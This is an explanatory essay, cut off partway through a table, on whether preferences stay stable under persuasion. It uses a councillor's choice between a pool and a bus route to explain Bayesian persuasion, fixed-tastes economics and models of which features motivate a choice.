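# Preferences that shift under persuasion: whether an agent's values can stay stable through a deliberation

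## What it means for a value to stay stable while others argue

Preferring one option to another means ranking it higher and usually choosing it when possible. Arguments can change these rankings, including during deliberation, when a person weighs arguments and counter-arguments, alone or with others, before taking a stance. Philosophers and economists disagree about what exactly changes when a ranking does, and therefore about whether a person's values can stay the same through deliberation.

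Suppose a town councillor has enough money either to renovate the public swimming pool or to keep a bus route that runs from an outlying estate to the hospital. Whichever she doesn't fund will close. Before the council debate, she prefers the pool because more residents use it. In the debate, speakers bring up the passengers without cars, the price of a taxi and the appointments people would miss. By the end, she prefers the bus.

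Her vote alone does not show why she switched. She may have learned a fact from a survey, which showed she was wrong to think that most passengers had another way to reach the hospital. Or she may have known this all along but ranked the options only by number of users, until the debate led her to count access for people without a car. Perhaps she had classed the bus as a convenience and came to see it as a need, meaning something a person must have to avoid serious harm, whether or not the person wants it. Or she may have come to want something different, and now cares most about the worst-off residents rather than about serving as many residents as possible.

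### Preferences and utilities

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. It belongs to an agent and compares one thing with another, so "the bus is a good service" does not express one. Some economists treat a preference as only a pattern in someone's choices. On that view, there is little to ask about the councillor beyond whether her choice changed, which it did. Mentalists reply that preferences are states of mind that guide choices and can explain them. They point out that people have preferences about things they cannot choose, such as which prize they win in a lottery. The dispute over what persuasion changes makes most sense on the mentalist reading.

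Decision theorists usually require a person's preferences to be complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, she either ranks one above the other or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if she ranks the pool above the bus and the bus above a new library wing, she also ranks the pool above the library wing.

The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and she will pay 10 cents to trade any stamp for one she prefers. Starting with A, she pays a dealer 10 cents to swap it for C, another 10 cents to swap C for B, and another 10 cents to swap B for A. She now has her old stamp and 30 cents less, and the dealer can start again. Critics can reject the argument's assumption that some sum of money is always worth paying for the better stamp, however much she has already lost. Some cycles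 also look almost reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person choosing between boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green one, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue one, and in each comparison the other colours seem equally good to her. A debate could lead the councillor into a similar cycle if each speaker compared a different pair of projects and emphasised a different feature.

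Some preferences that seem unstable under persuasion were probably incomplete beforehand. The councillor might have had no ranking of pool and bus before the debate. Some gaps like this can be filled in only one way, which she would find by thinking harder. Others can be filled in several ways, and some may never be filled because the options can't be compared. For example, a person may be unable to say whether the loss of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. If the councillor's gap could be filled in several ways, one debate might leave her preferring the bus and another the pool, without either overturning a preference she already held.

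When a person's preferences are complete and transitive, theorists can usually represent them with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to the options she prefers. The numbers do not measure pleasure, and in the simplest version only their order matters. To say how much more she prefers one option to another, theorists look at her preferences between gambles. They then use expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The usual theory holds that a rational agent prefers the option with the higher expected utility.

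Here are some invented utilities for the councillor.

| | Passengers have another way to the hospital | Passengers have no other way |
|---|---|---|
| Renovate the pool | 80 | 10 |
| Keep the bus | 40 | 60 |

Suppose that before the debate she gives a probability of 0.2 to the passengers having no other way. The pool then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 10 = 66, and the bus 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 44. She prefers the pool. The survey raises the probability to 0.7, the pool falls to 31, the bus rises to 54, and she switches. (The two options are level at a probability of 4/9, or about 0.44.)

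The switch could also come from a change in her utilities. If the probability stays at 0.2 but the utility of a renovated pool with passengers stranded falls from 10 to −110, because she now cares much more about those passengers, the pool comes to 64 − 22 = 42. The bus stays at 44, so she switches in this case too. We can't tell from her vote whether the probability or the utility changed. To find out, someone would have to ask her how likely she thinks it is that the passengers have no other way to travel, or watch how she ranks other projects. The table also has no separate place for a feature she has begun to consider, or for a new way of classifying the bus. A theorist can enter either as a change in the utilities, but that leaves out how the change came about.

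### Derived and fundamental preferences

A person has to pick one of two lottery tickets and does not mind which. Then she learns that the left ticket has won this week's draw, and she strongly prefers it. Her values have not changed, because she always wanted a winning ticket and has only found out which one it is. Her preference for the left ticket is a derived preference, one she holds because of a more basic preference together with a belief. A fundamental preference is one that is not derived in this way. The word "value" covers both fundamental preferences and the standards by which a person ranks many options at once, such as fairness between neighbourhoods.

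The councillor's preference for the pool derived from her wish to serve as many residents as possible and her belief that the pool did so. In the version where the survey changed her mind, her case resembles that of the person with the tickets. In the version where she came to care most about the worst off, a fundamental preference changed.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, followers of David Hume hold that reason can fault a preference only when it is inconsistent with other preferences or rests on a false belief. If they are right, a debate might have caused the councillor to have a new fundamental preference, but nobody could have reasoned her into one from consistent preferences and true beliefs. Their opponents answer that some preferences are a kind of belief, or that people can criticise what they want in light of what they would like to want.

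News can also change a fundamental preference, so we can't sort the cases by whether the person received information. Someone who has always loved company might learn from a letter that a close friend has died, and lose all taste for parties. Nothing she learned gave her a reason, by her earlier preferences, to stay at home. A harrowing story in the council chamber could change the councillor's fundamental preferences in the same way, and it would be easy to mistake that change for the result of learning something about buses.

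Some preferences seem to be fundamental, meaning that they don't rest on other preferences. If the councillor is asked why she wants the pool, then why she wants that, and so on, her answers might go on without end, come round in a circle, or stop. A finite mind has no room for endlessly many preferences. A circle looks like bad reasoning, since she can hardly defend the pool by her enthusiasm for public sport and then defend the enthusiasm by the pool. So the answers stop at something she just prefers. The step about circles is the weakest, because a person's attitudes might form a network in which each supports others and none is fundamental. Still, people do seem to stop in practice, most obviously in matters of taste.

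A preference can be fundamental by the definition above and still change when the person learns something new. The definition requires only that no other preference, together with a belief, is her reason for holding it. If "fundamental" meant that nothing she could learn would alter the preference, few preferences, perhaps none, would qualify. Most people want money and good looks, but not where envious neighbours would kill them for having them. Even someone who likes chocolate ice cream better than strawberry might change her mind on learning what was in it. Calling a preference fundamental therefore describes how it relates to her other preferences and leaves open whether it is stable.

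### Three questions in one word

The councillor's values can be called stable only relative to a stated set of arguments. Her new preference for the bus may survive every argument the other councillors can think of, yet change when a transport planner shows her that a minibus on request would cost a tenth as much. The most demanding set contains all the arguments there are. *A formal framework for deliberated judgment* (Cailloux and Meinard, 2018) uses something close to that ideal to define "deliberated judgment", which it introduces as a basis for advising decision-makers.

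Whether the change lasts is a separate question from whether her preference is stable under argument. A change lasts if it is still there when measured again after a stated time. Six weeks later she may want the pool again, though nobody has argued with her since, because her memory of the debate has faded and she has walked past the pool every morning. A preference may also last for years only because no one challenges it, and one that would withstand any argument may still shift with blood sugar, as appetites do, or with age, as tastes do.

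Or the question may be whether she would endorse the change. People have preferences about their own preferences, which philosophers call second-order preferences or meta-preferences. A smoker, for example, may wish that he did not want to smoke. The councillor might be glad that she now cares more about people without cars, or she might look back on the evening and feel that she got carried away. Elijah Millgram, a philosopher, imagines a car salesman who makes himself want the useless accessories he has to sell. When he loses the job, the dealer offers him a car fitted with all of them, but he does not act on the desire because he remembers how he acquired it. Millgram concludes that the desire was never genuine, though one could equally say that it was genuine and he disowned it. Either way, a person can stop acting on a preference because of how it came about, even if no one has argued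 against it.

### Argument and manipulation

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any attempt by another party to change someone's beliefs or preferences by what it says. Argument does this by offering reasons for the person to weigh. Manipulation is harder to define, and no definition has won general agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) distinguishes it from rational persuasion and coercion, and groups most definitions under three ideas. Some theorists hold that manipulation bypasses the target's reasoning, which would fit subliminal advertising if it worked, but not nagging, which the target can hardly miss. Others see it as trickery, such as making the councillor feel guilty about something she did not do, but this does not cover plain peer pressure. Still others describe it as pressure that stops short of coercion, though most of them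 apply this to only some cases. Gorin's *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014) argues that a person can manipulate another while giving only good reasons or sound arguments. In his example, Jacques believes that without God he would have no reason to live, and his cousin James, who stands to inherit from him, presents him with the most powerful arguments against God's existence. James leaves Jacques's powers of reasoning intact and relies on them. If Gorin is right, the councillor could have heard only sound arguments and still have reason to ask what the speakers intended.

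### Where the accounts part

Accounts differ on what the debate did to her. One, which the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker did most to establish, explains such switches by new information and leaves basic preferences fixed. Others hold that argument changes which features of the options count for her, the categories in which she describes them, or the preferences themselves. Accounts also differ on what a stable value would be. It might be one that no further argument would overturn, or it might be something that people partly form in the exchange, in which case the councillor had no finished value to protect when she walked in. These differences affect how we should expect persuasion to change people and for how long, and whether it is rational to listen to someone whose arguments may change one's values. They also bear on whether a group can reach a lasting consensus about what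 its members need, and whether the values of AI systems hold when people argue with them.

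## The view that argument changes beliefs and leaves basic preferences alone

On the simplest account, the councillor who switched from the pool to the bus wanted the same things after the debate as before it, and changed her mind only about how to get them. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker, 1977) defends a very bold form of this view. It takes its title, Latin for "there is no disputing about tastes", to mean that tastes are like the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. People usually take the saying as advice to stop arguing once a disagreement turns out to be about tastes.

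They did not claim to have proved this, and thought economists should judge it by how much it helps them explain. In their view, citing a change in taste doesn't explain a change in behaviour, because nothing limits how tastes can change, so the same explanation would fit any behaviour. An economist who rules out changes in taste has to look for another cause, such as a change in prices or incomes. Those explanations are easier to prove wrong. For example, if something becomes cheaper and people want less of it, the economist has to account for that without saying that their tastes changed.

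### Addiction, fashion and advertising

People seem to acquire tastes, so Stigler and Becker needed a way to describe this without any change in basic preferences. They distinguished the goods people buy from the things people ultimately want, which they called commodities. A person has a fixed utility function over commodities and produces each one from market goods, time and skill. Commodities aren't sold, but each has a shadow price, which is the value of the goods and time the person would need to produce a little more of it. Shadow prices can change while tastes stay the same.

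The economist Alfred Marshall remarked that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to be. Stigler and Becker replied that his taste stays the same and he becomes a better listener. A trained listener gets more appreciation from an hour of music than an untrained one, so the same amount of appreciation takes him less time, and he consumes more of it.

Heroin works the other way round. The commodity is euphoria, and using heroin now runs down what Stigler and Becker called "euphoric capital", so that the same euphoria later takes more of the drug. This raises the shadow price of euphoria, and the user consumes less of it. But if he cuts back only slightly when the price rises (economists call such demand inelastic), he may still need more heroin than before. If he goes from 10 units of euphoria to 9 while the heroin needed for each unit doubles from one dose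 to two, he takes 18 doses instead of 10, though he likes euphoria exactly as much as he always did. Stigler and Becker concluded that inelastic demand causes the addiction, whereas most people had supposed that addiction causes inelastic demand. They also predicted that a tax on a harmfully addictive good would mostly take money from addicts and reduce their use only a little.

Stigler and Becker suggested that fashions change while people's underlying desire for social distinction stays the same. People get distinction by adopting early what others will later approve. When some people gain it from a new style, the rest lose standing and have to follow. This would explain why fashion mostly affects things that other people can see and that don't last long. For example, there is more fashion in furniture than in housing, and none in car pistons.

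Their treatment of advertising comes closest to the council debate. They held that advertising supplies knowledge, "real or fancied", about what a product will do for the buyer, whereas John Kenneth Galbraith argued that it creates wants. In their simplest version, the amount of a commodity a household gets is Z = g × x, where x is the quantity of the product and g rises with advertising. If the product costs p, the commodity costs p/g, so an advertisement that raises g from 1 to 1.25 lowers the price of a £10 commodity to £8. The buyer may then want more of the product with no change in taste. On this account, the speakers who described the hospital passengers likewise raised the councillor's estimate of what the bus money buys.

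Stigler and Becker admitted they could not explain why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart, an awkward gap in a theory that gives everyone the same tastes. The councillor's case needs only the weaker claim that her own basic preferences stayed fixed.

### What a report should do to her estimate

A change in belief alone can produce her switch. With simpler invented numbers than those in the earlier table, the pool is worth 6 to her, and the bus is worth 10 if many residents depend on it and 2 if few do. She gives "many" a probability of 0.3, so the bus has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4, and she prefers the pool.

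Then she receives a report on who uses the bus. The report's answer is "many" with probability 0.8 if many residents depend on the bus, and with probability 0.2 if few do. The councillor is a Bayesian, meaning that she revises her probabilities by Bayes's rule. Before opening the report, she gives a probability of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 to a correct answer of "many" and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 to an incorrect one, for a total of 0.38. If the answer is "many", she should therefore believe it with probability 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63. If the answer is "few", the same calculation gives a probability of about 0.10 that many residents depend on the bus.

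| The report says | Chance of this | Her new probability of "many" | The bus is now worth | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Many" | 0.38 | 0.63 | about 7.05 | the bus |
| "Few" | 0.62 | 0.10 | about 2.77 | the pool |

If we weight the two new values of the bus by their chances, we get 0.38 × 7.05 + 0.62 × 2.77, which is 4.4 again. This would happen with any report whose reliability she judged correctly. If she expected to value the bus more highly tomorrow, whatever the report said, she would already have reason to value it more highly today.

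We can test the belief-only view because a Bayesian with fixed preferences cannot expect an argument to move her estimate in a particular direction. Suppose the councillor says of a certain speaker, "Whatever he tells me, I'll come out keener on the bus." Then either she is misjudging how strong his words are as evidence, or he is going to change something other than her beliefs. Persuasion that predictably moves people one way therefore counts against the belief-only view, unless they misjudge the source.

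But people misjudge sources often enough for it to matter. Suppose the bus company wrote the report and would have printed "many" regardless of what it found. A councillor who knows this learns nothing from the report and stays at 4.4. One who mistakes it for the honest report above will move to 7.05 every time, even though her preferences stay the same. Her case would fit Stigler and Becker's view, since they accepted that advertisers can misinform their customers.

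The test also depends on whose expectations we use. A transport planner who already knows that many residents depend on the bus thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the honest report will show this. He therefore expects her estimate to rise to 0.8 × 7.05 + 0.2 × 2.77, or about 6.2, so he can predict which way it will move even though she can't. If most of the town underrates the number of passengers, one accurate report will tend to move most of the town the same way. We therefore learn little from a single debate in which the whole room swings towards the bus. We would learn more if a speaker moved audiences towards whichever side had hired him, on one topic after another, when the audiences knew he was for hire.

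### How far a persuader can move a choice

The averaging rule applies to the councillor's estimates, but not necessarily to her votes. Before the report she was certain to choose the pool, so her choice could move only toward the bus, and afterwards there is a 0.38 chance that she will choose it. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how much a persuader can gain from this when the listener is fully rational and knows what the persuader is doing.

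Their main example is a prosecutor trying to persuade a judge. Both initially think the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge wants the right verdict and minds both kinds of mistake equally, so she convicts if she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts at exactly 0.5.) The prosecutor wants a conviction either way. He decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, and the law requires him to report everything the investigation finds.

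If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge always acquits, and if his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30 per cent of the time. But he can do better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent, so this investigation incriminates 30 guilty and 30 innocent defendants and clears the other 40. When the judge sees an incriminating result, the probability of guilt is 30/60, or 0.5, and she convicts. She convicts 60 of the 100, even though she knows that 70 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions.

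Her beliefs still average 0.3, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The same rule limits him to 60 per cent. She convicts only when her belief is at least 0.5, and her beliefs must average 0.3, so she can convict in at most 0.3/0.5 of cases. He reaches that limit because she is only just willing to convict when she does, and is certain that the defendant is innocent when she acquits.

Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that a persuader who can choose any investigation can produce any spread of beliefs that averages to the listener's starting belief. He can therefore find his best strategy with a graph. He plots his payoff against the listener's belief, joins points on the graph with straight lines, and finds the greatest height these lines reach at her starting belief. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 for beliefs of 0.5 or more. The line from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1) has a height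 of 0.6 at the starting belief of 0.3, which gives the prosecutor his 60 per cent.

The judge gains nothing from this. She reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone. An investigation that always revealed the truth would have made her right every time.

The councillor is in the same position as the judge. Her probability of "many" starts at 0.3, and she is willing to choose the bus once that probability reaches 0.5, which makes the bus worth 6 to her. If bus campaigners could design the survey but had to publish the result, they could get her to choose the bus 60 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for the report in the table and 30 per cent for a perfect survey. Averaged over the possible results, the bus would still be worth 4.4 to her. A persuader may therefore win many votes without changing anyone's preferences.

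The prosecutor succeeds because he cannot hide or distort what he finds. Kamenica and Gentzkow pointed to *Brady v. Maryland*, a US Supreme Court ruling that requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. They also showed that a persuader without this commitment can never gain more than one who has it, so 60 per cent is the limit when the judge is rational and shares the prosecutor's starting belief. A persuader who fools his listener, like the bus company that always prints "many", can exceed that limit.

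Sometimes the persuader can gain nothing. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara) describes a politician who wants a bureaucrat to work harder and can run a policy experiment whose results he will see. His effort rises with his estimate of an unknown quantity, but by less and less as the estimate grows. Good news therefore raises his effort less than equally bad news lowers it, so if the two start with the same belief, no experiment raises his effort on average.

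### Whether a change of taste is too easy to invoke

Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, call the belief-only picture "elegant and parsimonious" but doubt that it covers every case. They imagine a capitalist businessman who survives a plane crash and decides to devote his life to charity, and someone who gives up racist preferences after bonding with a new neighbour. Attributing these changes to information alone seems wrong to them. A defender could answer that the businessman learned how easily he might die and that the other person learned what the neighbour was like. This is quite plausible for the neighbour case but less so for the businessman, who presumably knew before the crash that planes could kill him.

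They also argue that people can stop caring about something without forgetting anything. In their example, a poor person gradually becomes rich and stops considering how the options bear on poverty, though he remembers everything he knew about it. I think this example is weak evidence against Stigler and Becker, who would expect a rise in income to change behaviour.

The councillor's case is harder for defenders of this view to explain. If she goes back to preferring the pool six weeks later, can still recite the survey's figures and faces the same costs, it is difficult to say what she has unlearned. Dietrich and List left open whether a theorist could redescribe every such case as learning, though they reported largely negative answers from work in progress. The next section covers their own model, in which different features of the options come to motivate the agent.

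In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2008), the philosopher Richard Bradley compares three models that differ in what they hold fixed. In the most restrictive, only the agent's information changes, as when the councillor reads the report. The next also lets her prior beliefs change. A speaker might leave her thinking that "many" has a probability of 0.6, even though she can't name any fact she has learned, and the bus would then be worth 6.8. The most general model also lets her fundamental desires change, as when she comes to care much more about stranded passengers. Seen this way, fixed tastes are a special case of a wider theory, and a theorist who assumes them has to show that the special case is enough.

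A defender of this view can describe the options more finely. Perhaps the councillor never had a preference about "the bus" as such, only about buses that carry a certain number of people without cars, to certain appointments, at a certain saving in taxi fares. She would then have learned from the debate which of these buses she was voting on. But twenty yes-or-no features give more than a million possible buses, and before the debate she would have needed to rank them all and assign each a probability. Nobody holds that many separate beliefs. An economist can reply that she only has to choose as if she did. That is a reasonable standard for a model of choices, but meeting it doesn't show whether the debate changed her beliefs or her preferences.

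Defenders of fixed tastes can still object that if a theorist may say the councillor's preferences changed whenever her vote did, no vote could prove the theorist wrong. In *Where do preferences come from?* (2012), Dietrich and List respond to the objection that their account has so many degrees of freedom that it may be unfalsifiable.

But beliefs can be just as easy to invoke. If the survey did not persuade the councillor, perhaps she came to believe that voters would reward her for saving the bus, or that the pool's builders were unreliable. Economists can invoke commodities such as social distinction just as freely. Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes* describes how Becker himself later explained advertising differently, when he and Kevin Murphy applied the theory of complements, which are goods that people value more when they have them together. Economists can therefore explain the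 same advertisement in more than one way without settling whether anyone's tastes changed.

The appeal to simplicity is strongest when someone has measured the councillor's beliefs as well as her vote. If her probability of "many" stayed at 0.3 but she now prefers the bus, a defender of fixed preferences has to say which other belief changed and find evidence of that change besides her vote.

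## The view that argument changes which features count

Suppose the debate left the councillor's probabilities unchanged, but she now prefers the bus. On Dietrich and List's account, a project has many properties, but only some of them, her motivating properties, affect her ranking at any one time. Before the debate, a project's popularity affected her ranking. She also knew how useful each project would be to people without cars, but she didn't care about that until the speakers persuaded her to.

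Dietrich and List leave it to psychologists to say how a property comes to motivate someone. It might happen through attention, emotion, a better grasp of what the property is like, or simply awareness of it. In one of their examples, a person who used to choose food for its rich taste gets gallstones and starts choosing it for how healthy it is. Argument is therefore only one possible cause, and a photograph of a stranded patient might have the same effect as a speech.

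### One way of weighing, several rankings

In the simplest version of the model, a project either has a property or lacks it. Say that a project is popular if most residents use it, and that it gives access if it helps people without cars get where they need to go. The pool is popular and the bus gives access. Dietrich and List suppose that the councillor also has a weighing relation, which ranks sets of properties. Hers might be

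{popular, access} > {access} > {popular} > { }

where { } is the empty set. To compare two projects, she looks only at the motivating properties each one has and prefers the project with the higher-ranked set.

| What motivates her | What counts for the pool | What counts for the bus | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity only | popular | nothing | the pool |
| Popularity and access | popular | access | the bus |
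| Access only | nothing | access | the bus |
| Neither | nothing | nothing | neither |

The debate makes access one of the properties that motivate her, and she switches to the bus. Even before the debate, she would have ranked access above popularity if both had motivated her.

In symbols, M is the set of her motivating properties, and M(x) is the set of those that option x has. Writing x ≽ y for "she likes x at least as much as y", the model requires that, for every M and every pair of options,

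x ≽ y in M ⇔ M(x) ≥ M(y),

where ≥ is the weighing relation. M can change from one day to the next, but ≥ stays the same.

A change in M alone can turn a selfish choice into a cooperative one. In the prisoner's dilemma that Dietrich and List use, two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, he gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose each player weighs an outcome by adding up the sums of money that motivate him. A player who cares only about his own money defects, because he then gets 3 instead of 2, or 1 instead of 0. If the other player's money also motivates him, he cooperates under the same rule for adding up the money, because the total is then 4 instead of 3, or 3 instead of 2.

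Dietrich and List's 2011 model handles properties that come in degrees. Each option has a position x_j on each dimension j, and the agent's utility is the sum of the values she gives to its positions on the set S of dimensions that motivate her:

u_S(x) = Σ v_j(x_j), summed over the dimensions j in S.

If the councillor values the pool's popularity at 8 and the bus's at 3, she prefers the pool when only popularity counts. If access also counts, and she values the pool's access at 1 and the bus's at 9, she prefers the bus by 12 to 9.

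### Why two axioms are enough

The model would explain nothing if a theorist gave the councillor an unrelated ranking for every set of motivating properties, so Dietrich and List connect the rankings with two axioms.

- **Only motivating properties motivate.** If two options have the same motivating properties, she is indifferent between them. In symbols, if M(x) = M(y), then x ~ y in M.
- **Properties that neither option has make no difference.** If new properties start to motivate her and neither option has any of them, she ranks the two options as before. In symbols, if M′ contains M, and neither x nor y has any property that is in M′ but not in M, then x ≽ y in M ⇔ x ≽ y in M′.

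For example, if a speaker also persuades her to care about flood protection, her choice between the pool and the bus should not change, because neither provides it.

Their theorem also requires that if M and M′ are both possible states for her, so is the state in which only the properties common to both motivate her. Given this condition, her preferences satisfy the two axioms if and only if a single weighing relation generates her ranking in every state.

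A single weighing relation clearly satisfies the axioms. To prove the converse, Dietrich and List build the relation from the agent's preferences. If in some state she prefers an option whose only motivating property is access over one whose only motivating property is popularity, they put {access} above {popular}. But another pair of options, in another state, might imply the opposite ranking of the same two sets.

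Suppose that options x and y have the motivating sets A and B in state M, and that options x′ and y′ have the same two sets in state M′. Reducing M to the properties it shares with M′ removes no property that x or y has, because every member of A and B belongs to both states. By the axiom about properties that neither option has, she therefore ranks x and y in the shared state as she did in M. For the same reason, she ranks x′ and y′ there as she did in M′. In the shared state, x has the same motivating properties as x′, and y the same as y′, so she is indifferent between x and x′ and between y and y′. Her ranking of x against y in M must therefore match her ranking of x′ against y′ in M′.

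The proof fails if the shared state is impossible for her. Suppose she can be motivated by popularity and access, by popularity and cheapness, or by all three, but never by popularity alone. One project is popular and cheap, another is popular and gives access, and a third has none of these properties. When popularity and access motivate her, the cheap project counts only as popular, and she might prefer it to the third. When popularity and cheapness motivate her, the project that gives access counts only as popular, and she might prefer the third to it. No single weighing relation could generate these preferences, because it would have to rank being merely popular both above and below having none of the three properties. Dietrich and List showed that preferences like these can still satisfy both axioms.

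They also considered a stronger axiom, under which a new motivating property could not change her ranking of two options that both have it. They did not want to assume this in general, because the effect of one property may depend on which others motivate her. Suppose the pool and the bus both serve a poor district. Once poverty motivates the councillor, she may give access more weight than before. The weighing relation can represent this by ranking {popular} above {access} but {access, poor district} above {popular, poor district}. The additive formula of 2011 can't, because it adds the same amount to both projects.

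### What would count as evidence

On this account, the councillor may want the pool again six weeks later because access has stopped motivating her. Dietrich and List point out that it is hard to explain every change by learning when people switch back and forth, since a Bayesian who has ruled out a possibility does not bring it back. They also describe an alcoholic who stays out of a bar because he expects the attractions of wine to motivate him once he is inside, even though he does not expect to learn anything about wine there.

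Dietrich and List's historical evidence is weaker. In 1960, income and class were strong predictors of how Americans voted, but by 2000 race was the main dividing line, and several states had changed sides. They attribute this to a change in which political dimensions motivated voters. But they acknowledge that the parties may also have changed their positions, and voters could then have switched without caring about anything new. They also mention buyers who gave up big cars for small ones, though buyers already knew that big cars burn more fuel. Fuel had also become more expensive, and they only presume that the change in taste would remain after accounting for the price.

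An experiment on fake news comes closer to separating beliefs from motivating properties. Barrera and colleagues found that exposure to false claims about the European refugee crisis increased people's intention to vote for the far right. Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze (2022) write in *Revealed Deliberate Preference Change* that this happened even though fact-checking may have left voters' beliefs unchanged. The experimenters suggested that the claims had made voters think more about migration. If so, a politician who can't win the argument about migration could still gain support by getting voters to think about it. The political scientist William Riker described how politicians win support by changing the dimensions on which people judge a policy, and they can do this without saying anything false.

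Dietrich and List reply to the objection that their model is too flexible to test by saying that the theorist has to add a hypothesis about which properties can motivate the person, which situations bring them to mind, or how she weighs them. One such hypothesis is that at most three properties can motivate the councillor at once. Each project would then have one of at most eight combinations of these properties, so her ranking could have at most eight levels. If she strictly ranks nine projects from best to worst in a single state, the hypothesis is false.

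### Reading the relevant features off choices

Boissonnet and colleagues try to identify the motivating properties, which they call relevant attributes, from choices alone. Their main example is a recruiter who ranks candidates by education, gender (1 for a woman, 2 for a man) and experience. In that order, a woman with an education score of 4 and no experience is (4, 1, 0), and a man with the same education and two years' experience is (4, 2, 2).

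If the recruiter prefers the man, education can't be the reason, because both candidates have the same amount. To find out whether gender or experience made the difference, an analyst looks for pairs of candidates who differ in only one of the two. If she ranks one candidate above another who differs only in gender, then gender is relevant. If she is indifferent whenever candidates differ only in gender or only in experience, the analyst cannot separate the two attributes and counts both as relevant. The recruiter need not know that gender affects her choices, so the method can detect discrimination that she would sincerely deny.

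We can apply the same method to the councillor, using two clinics that differ only in that one is easy to reach without a car. If she was indifferent between them before the debate and now prefers the one that is easy to reach, access has become relevant to her. If she already preferred it, access was relevant before the debate, and we need another explanation for her switch to the bus.

Boissonnet and colleagues record the relevant attributes in each period t as a vector m_t, with a 1 for each relevant attribute and a 0 for each irrelevant one. They multiply each candidate's scores by this vector, which turns the irrelevant scores into zeros. If only education and experience are relevant, the man above becomes (4, 0, 2). An axiom they call Restricted Reversals requires that if two candidates look the same after this step as two others did in an earlier period, the recruiter ranks the two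 pairs in the same way. In symbols, writing ∘ for the multiplication and ≽_t for her ranking in period t,

if x∘m_t = x′∘m_t′ and y∘m_t = y′∘m_t′, then x ≽_t y ⇔ x′ ≽_t′ y′.

Suppose that when education and experience are relevant, she prefers an uneducated candidate with two years' experience to an uneducated candidate with none. If only experience is relevant later, she should prefer anyone with two years' experience to anyone with none, whatever their education. If she is indifferent between two such candidates, she violates the Restricted Reversals axiom. Boissonnet and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy this axiom if and only if one fixed ordering of the remaining scores explains them in every period. This ordering corresponds to Dietrich and List's weighing relation.

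### A preference about what to care about

Dietrich and List's model leaves open whether a person chooses her motivating properties. Boissonnet and colleagues describe someone who decides which attributes should count, as a recruiter might after noticing that she favours men. They want her successive decisions to be consistent, so they add an axiom called Acyclicity. Under this axiom, once she has changed which attributes are relevant, she may move to a different set only if the new set differs on some attribute that she left alone the first time.

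Suppose the recruiter at first counts only experience, so her vector, again in the order education, gender, experience, is (0, 0, 1). She realises that men in this market have more experience and that her rule is unfair to women, so she makes experience irrelevant and gender relevant, which gives (0, 1, 0). (Boissonnet and colleagues first list experience before gender, but their account of this change fits the order used here.) She could instead have counted both attributes, (0, 1, 1), or neither, (0, 0, 0). Because she turned those options down, Acyclicity rules out choosing them later, or going back to (0, 0, 1), while education remains irrelevant. If she comes to see education as a fair criterion, she can make it relevant and drop gender, which gives (1, 0, 0).

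Their main theorem is that preferences satisfy both Restricted Reversals and Acyclicity if and only if the following account fits them:

- a fixed ordering of attributes, together with m_t, gives her ranking of the candidates in each period;
- in each period she is aware of certain attributes, meaning that she can question whether they should count;
- she has a meta-preference, here a fixed ranking of all the vectors she might adopt, and m_t+1 is the highest-ranked vector she can reach by changing only attributes she is aware of.

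This ranking of vectors is a meta-preference because each vector gives the recruiter a different preference over candidates. The limit on awareness is needed to explain why she changes vectors more than once. If she could question every attribute at the start, she would go straight to her favourite vector and stay there.

To construct the meta-preference, Boissonnet and colleagues assume that the agent was aware of exactly the attributes she changed. They then rank the vector she adopted above every other vector she could have reached by changing some or all of those attributes. Acyclicity ensures that these rankings do not contradict one another, and a standard theorem extends them to a complete ranking. They therefore infer both her awareness and her meta-preference from her choices, and other levels of awareness could often fit the same choices.

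The two models treat the councillor's relapse differently. If popularity and access are the only attributes involved, she goes from (1, 0) to (1, 1) and back to (1, 0). Dietrich and List can accept this as an ordinary change in what motivates her. But the relapse violates Acyclicity, because she reverses her decision about access though nothing else has changed. Boissonnet and colleagues would conclude that she did not deliberate consistently, and they name nudges and conformism as typical causes of such changes. If the cost of the bus had become relevant in the meantime, her return to the pool could pass their test.

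### The same arguments in a different order

The order in which people become aware of attributes can affect their final preferences, even if they start with the same preferences and the same meta-preference. Boissonnet and colleagues show this with two voters who both like candidates with strong convictions and dislike corruption. At first, no attribute is relevant to either voter. Each then chooses which attributes should count so that her favourite candidate looks as good as possible. Boissonnet and colleagues call this motivated preference change.

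They measure a candidate's convictions by squaring the difference between his support for social policies and his conservatism, and then subtracting his corruption score. The invented scores in this table fit their conditions.

| | Social policies | Conservatism | Corruption | Value from convictions | Value after counting corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate D | 1 | −1 | −1 | 4 | 5 |
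| Candidate R | −1 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 4 |

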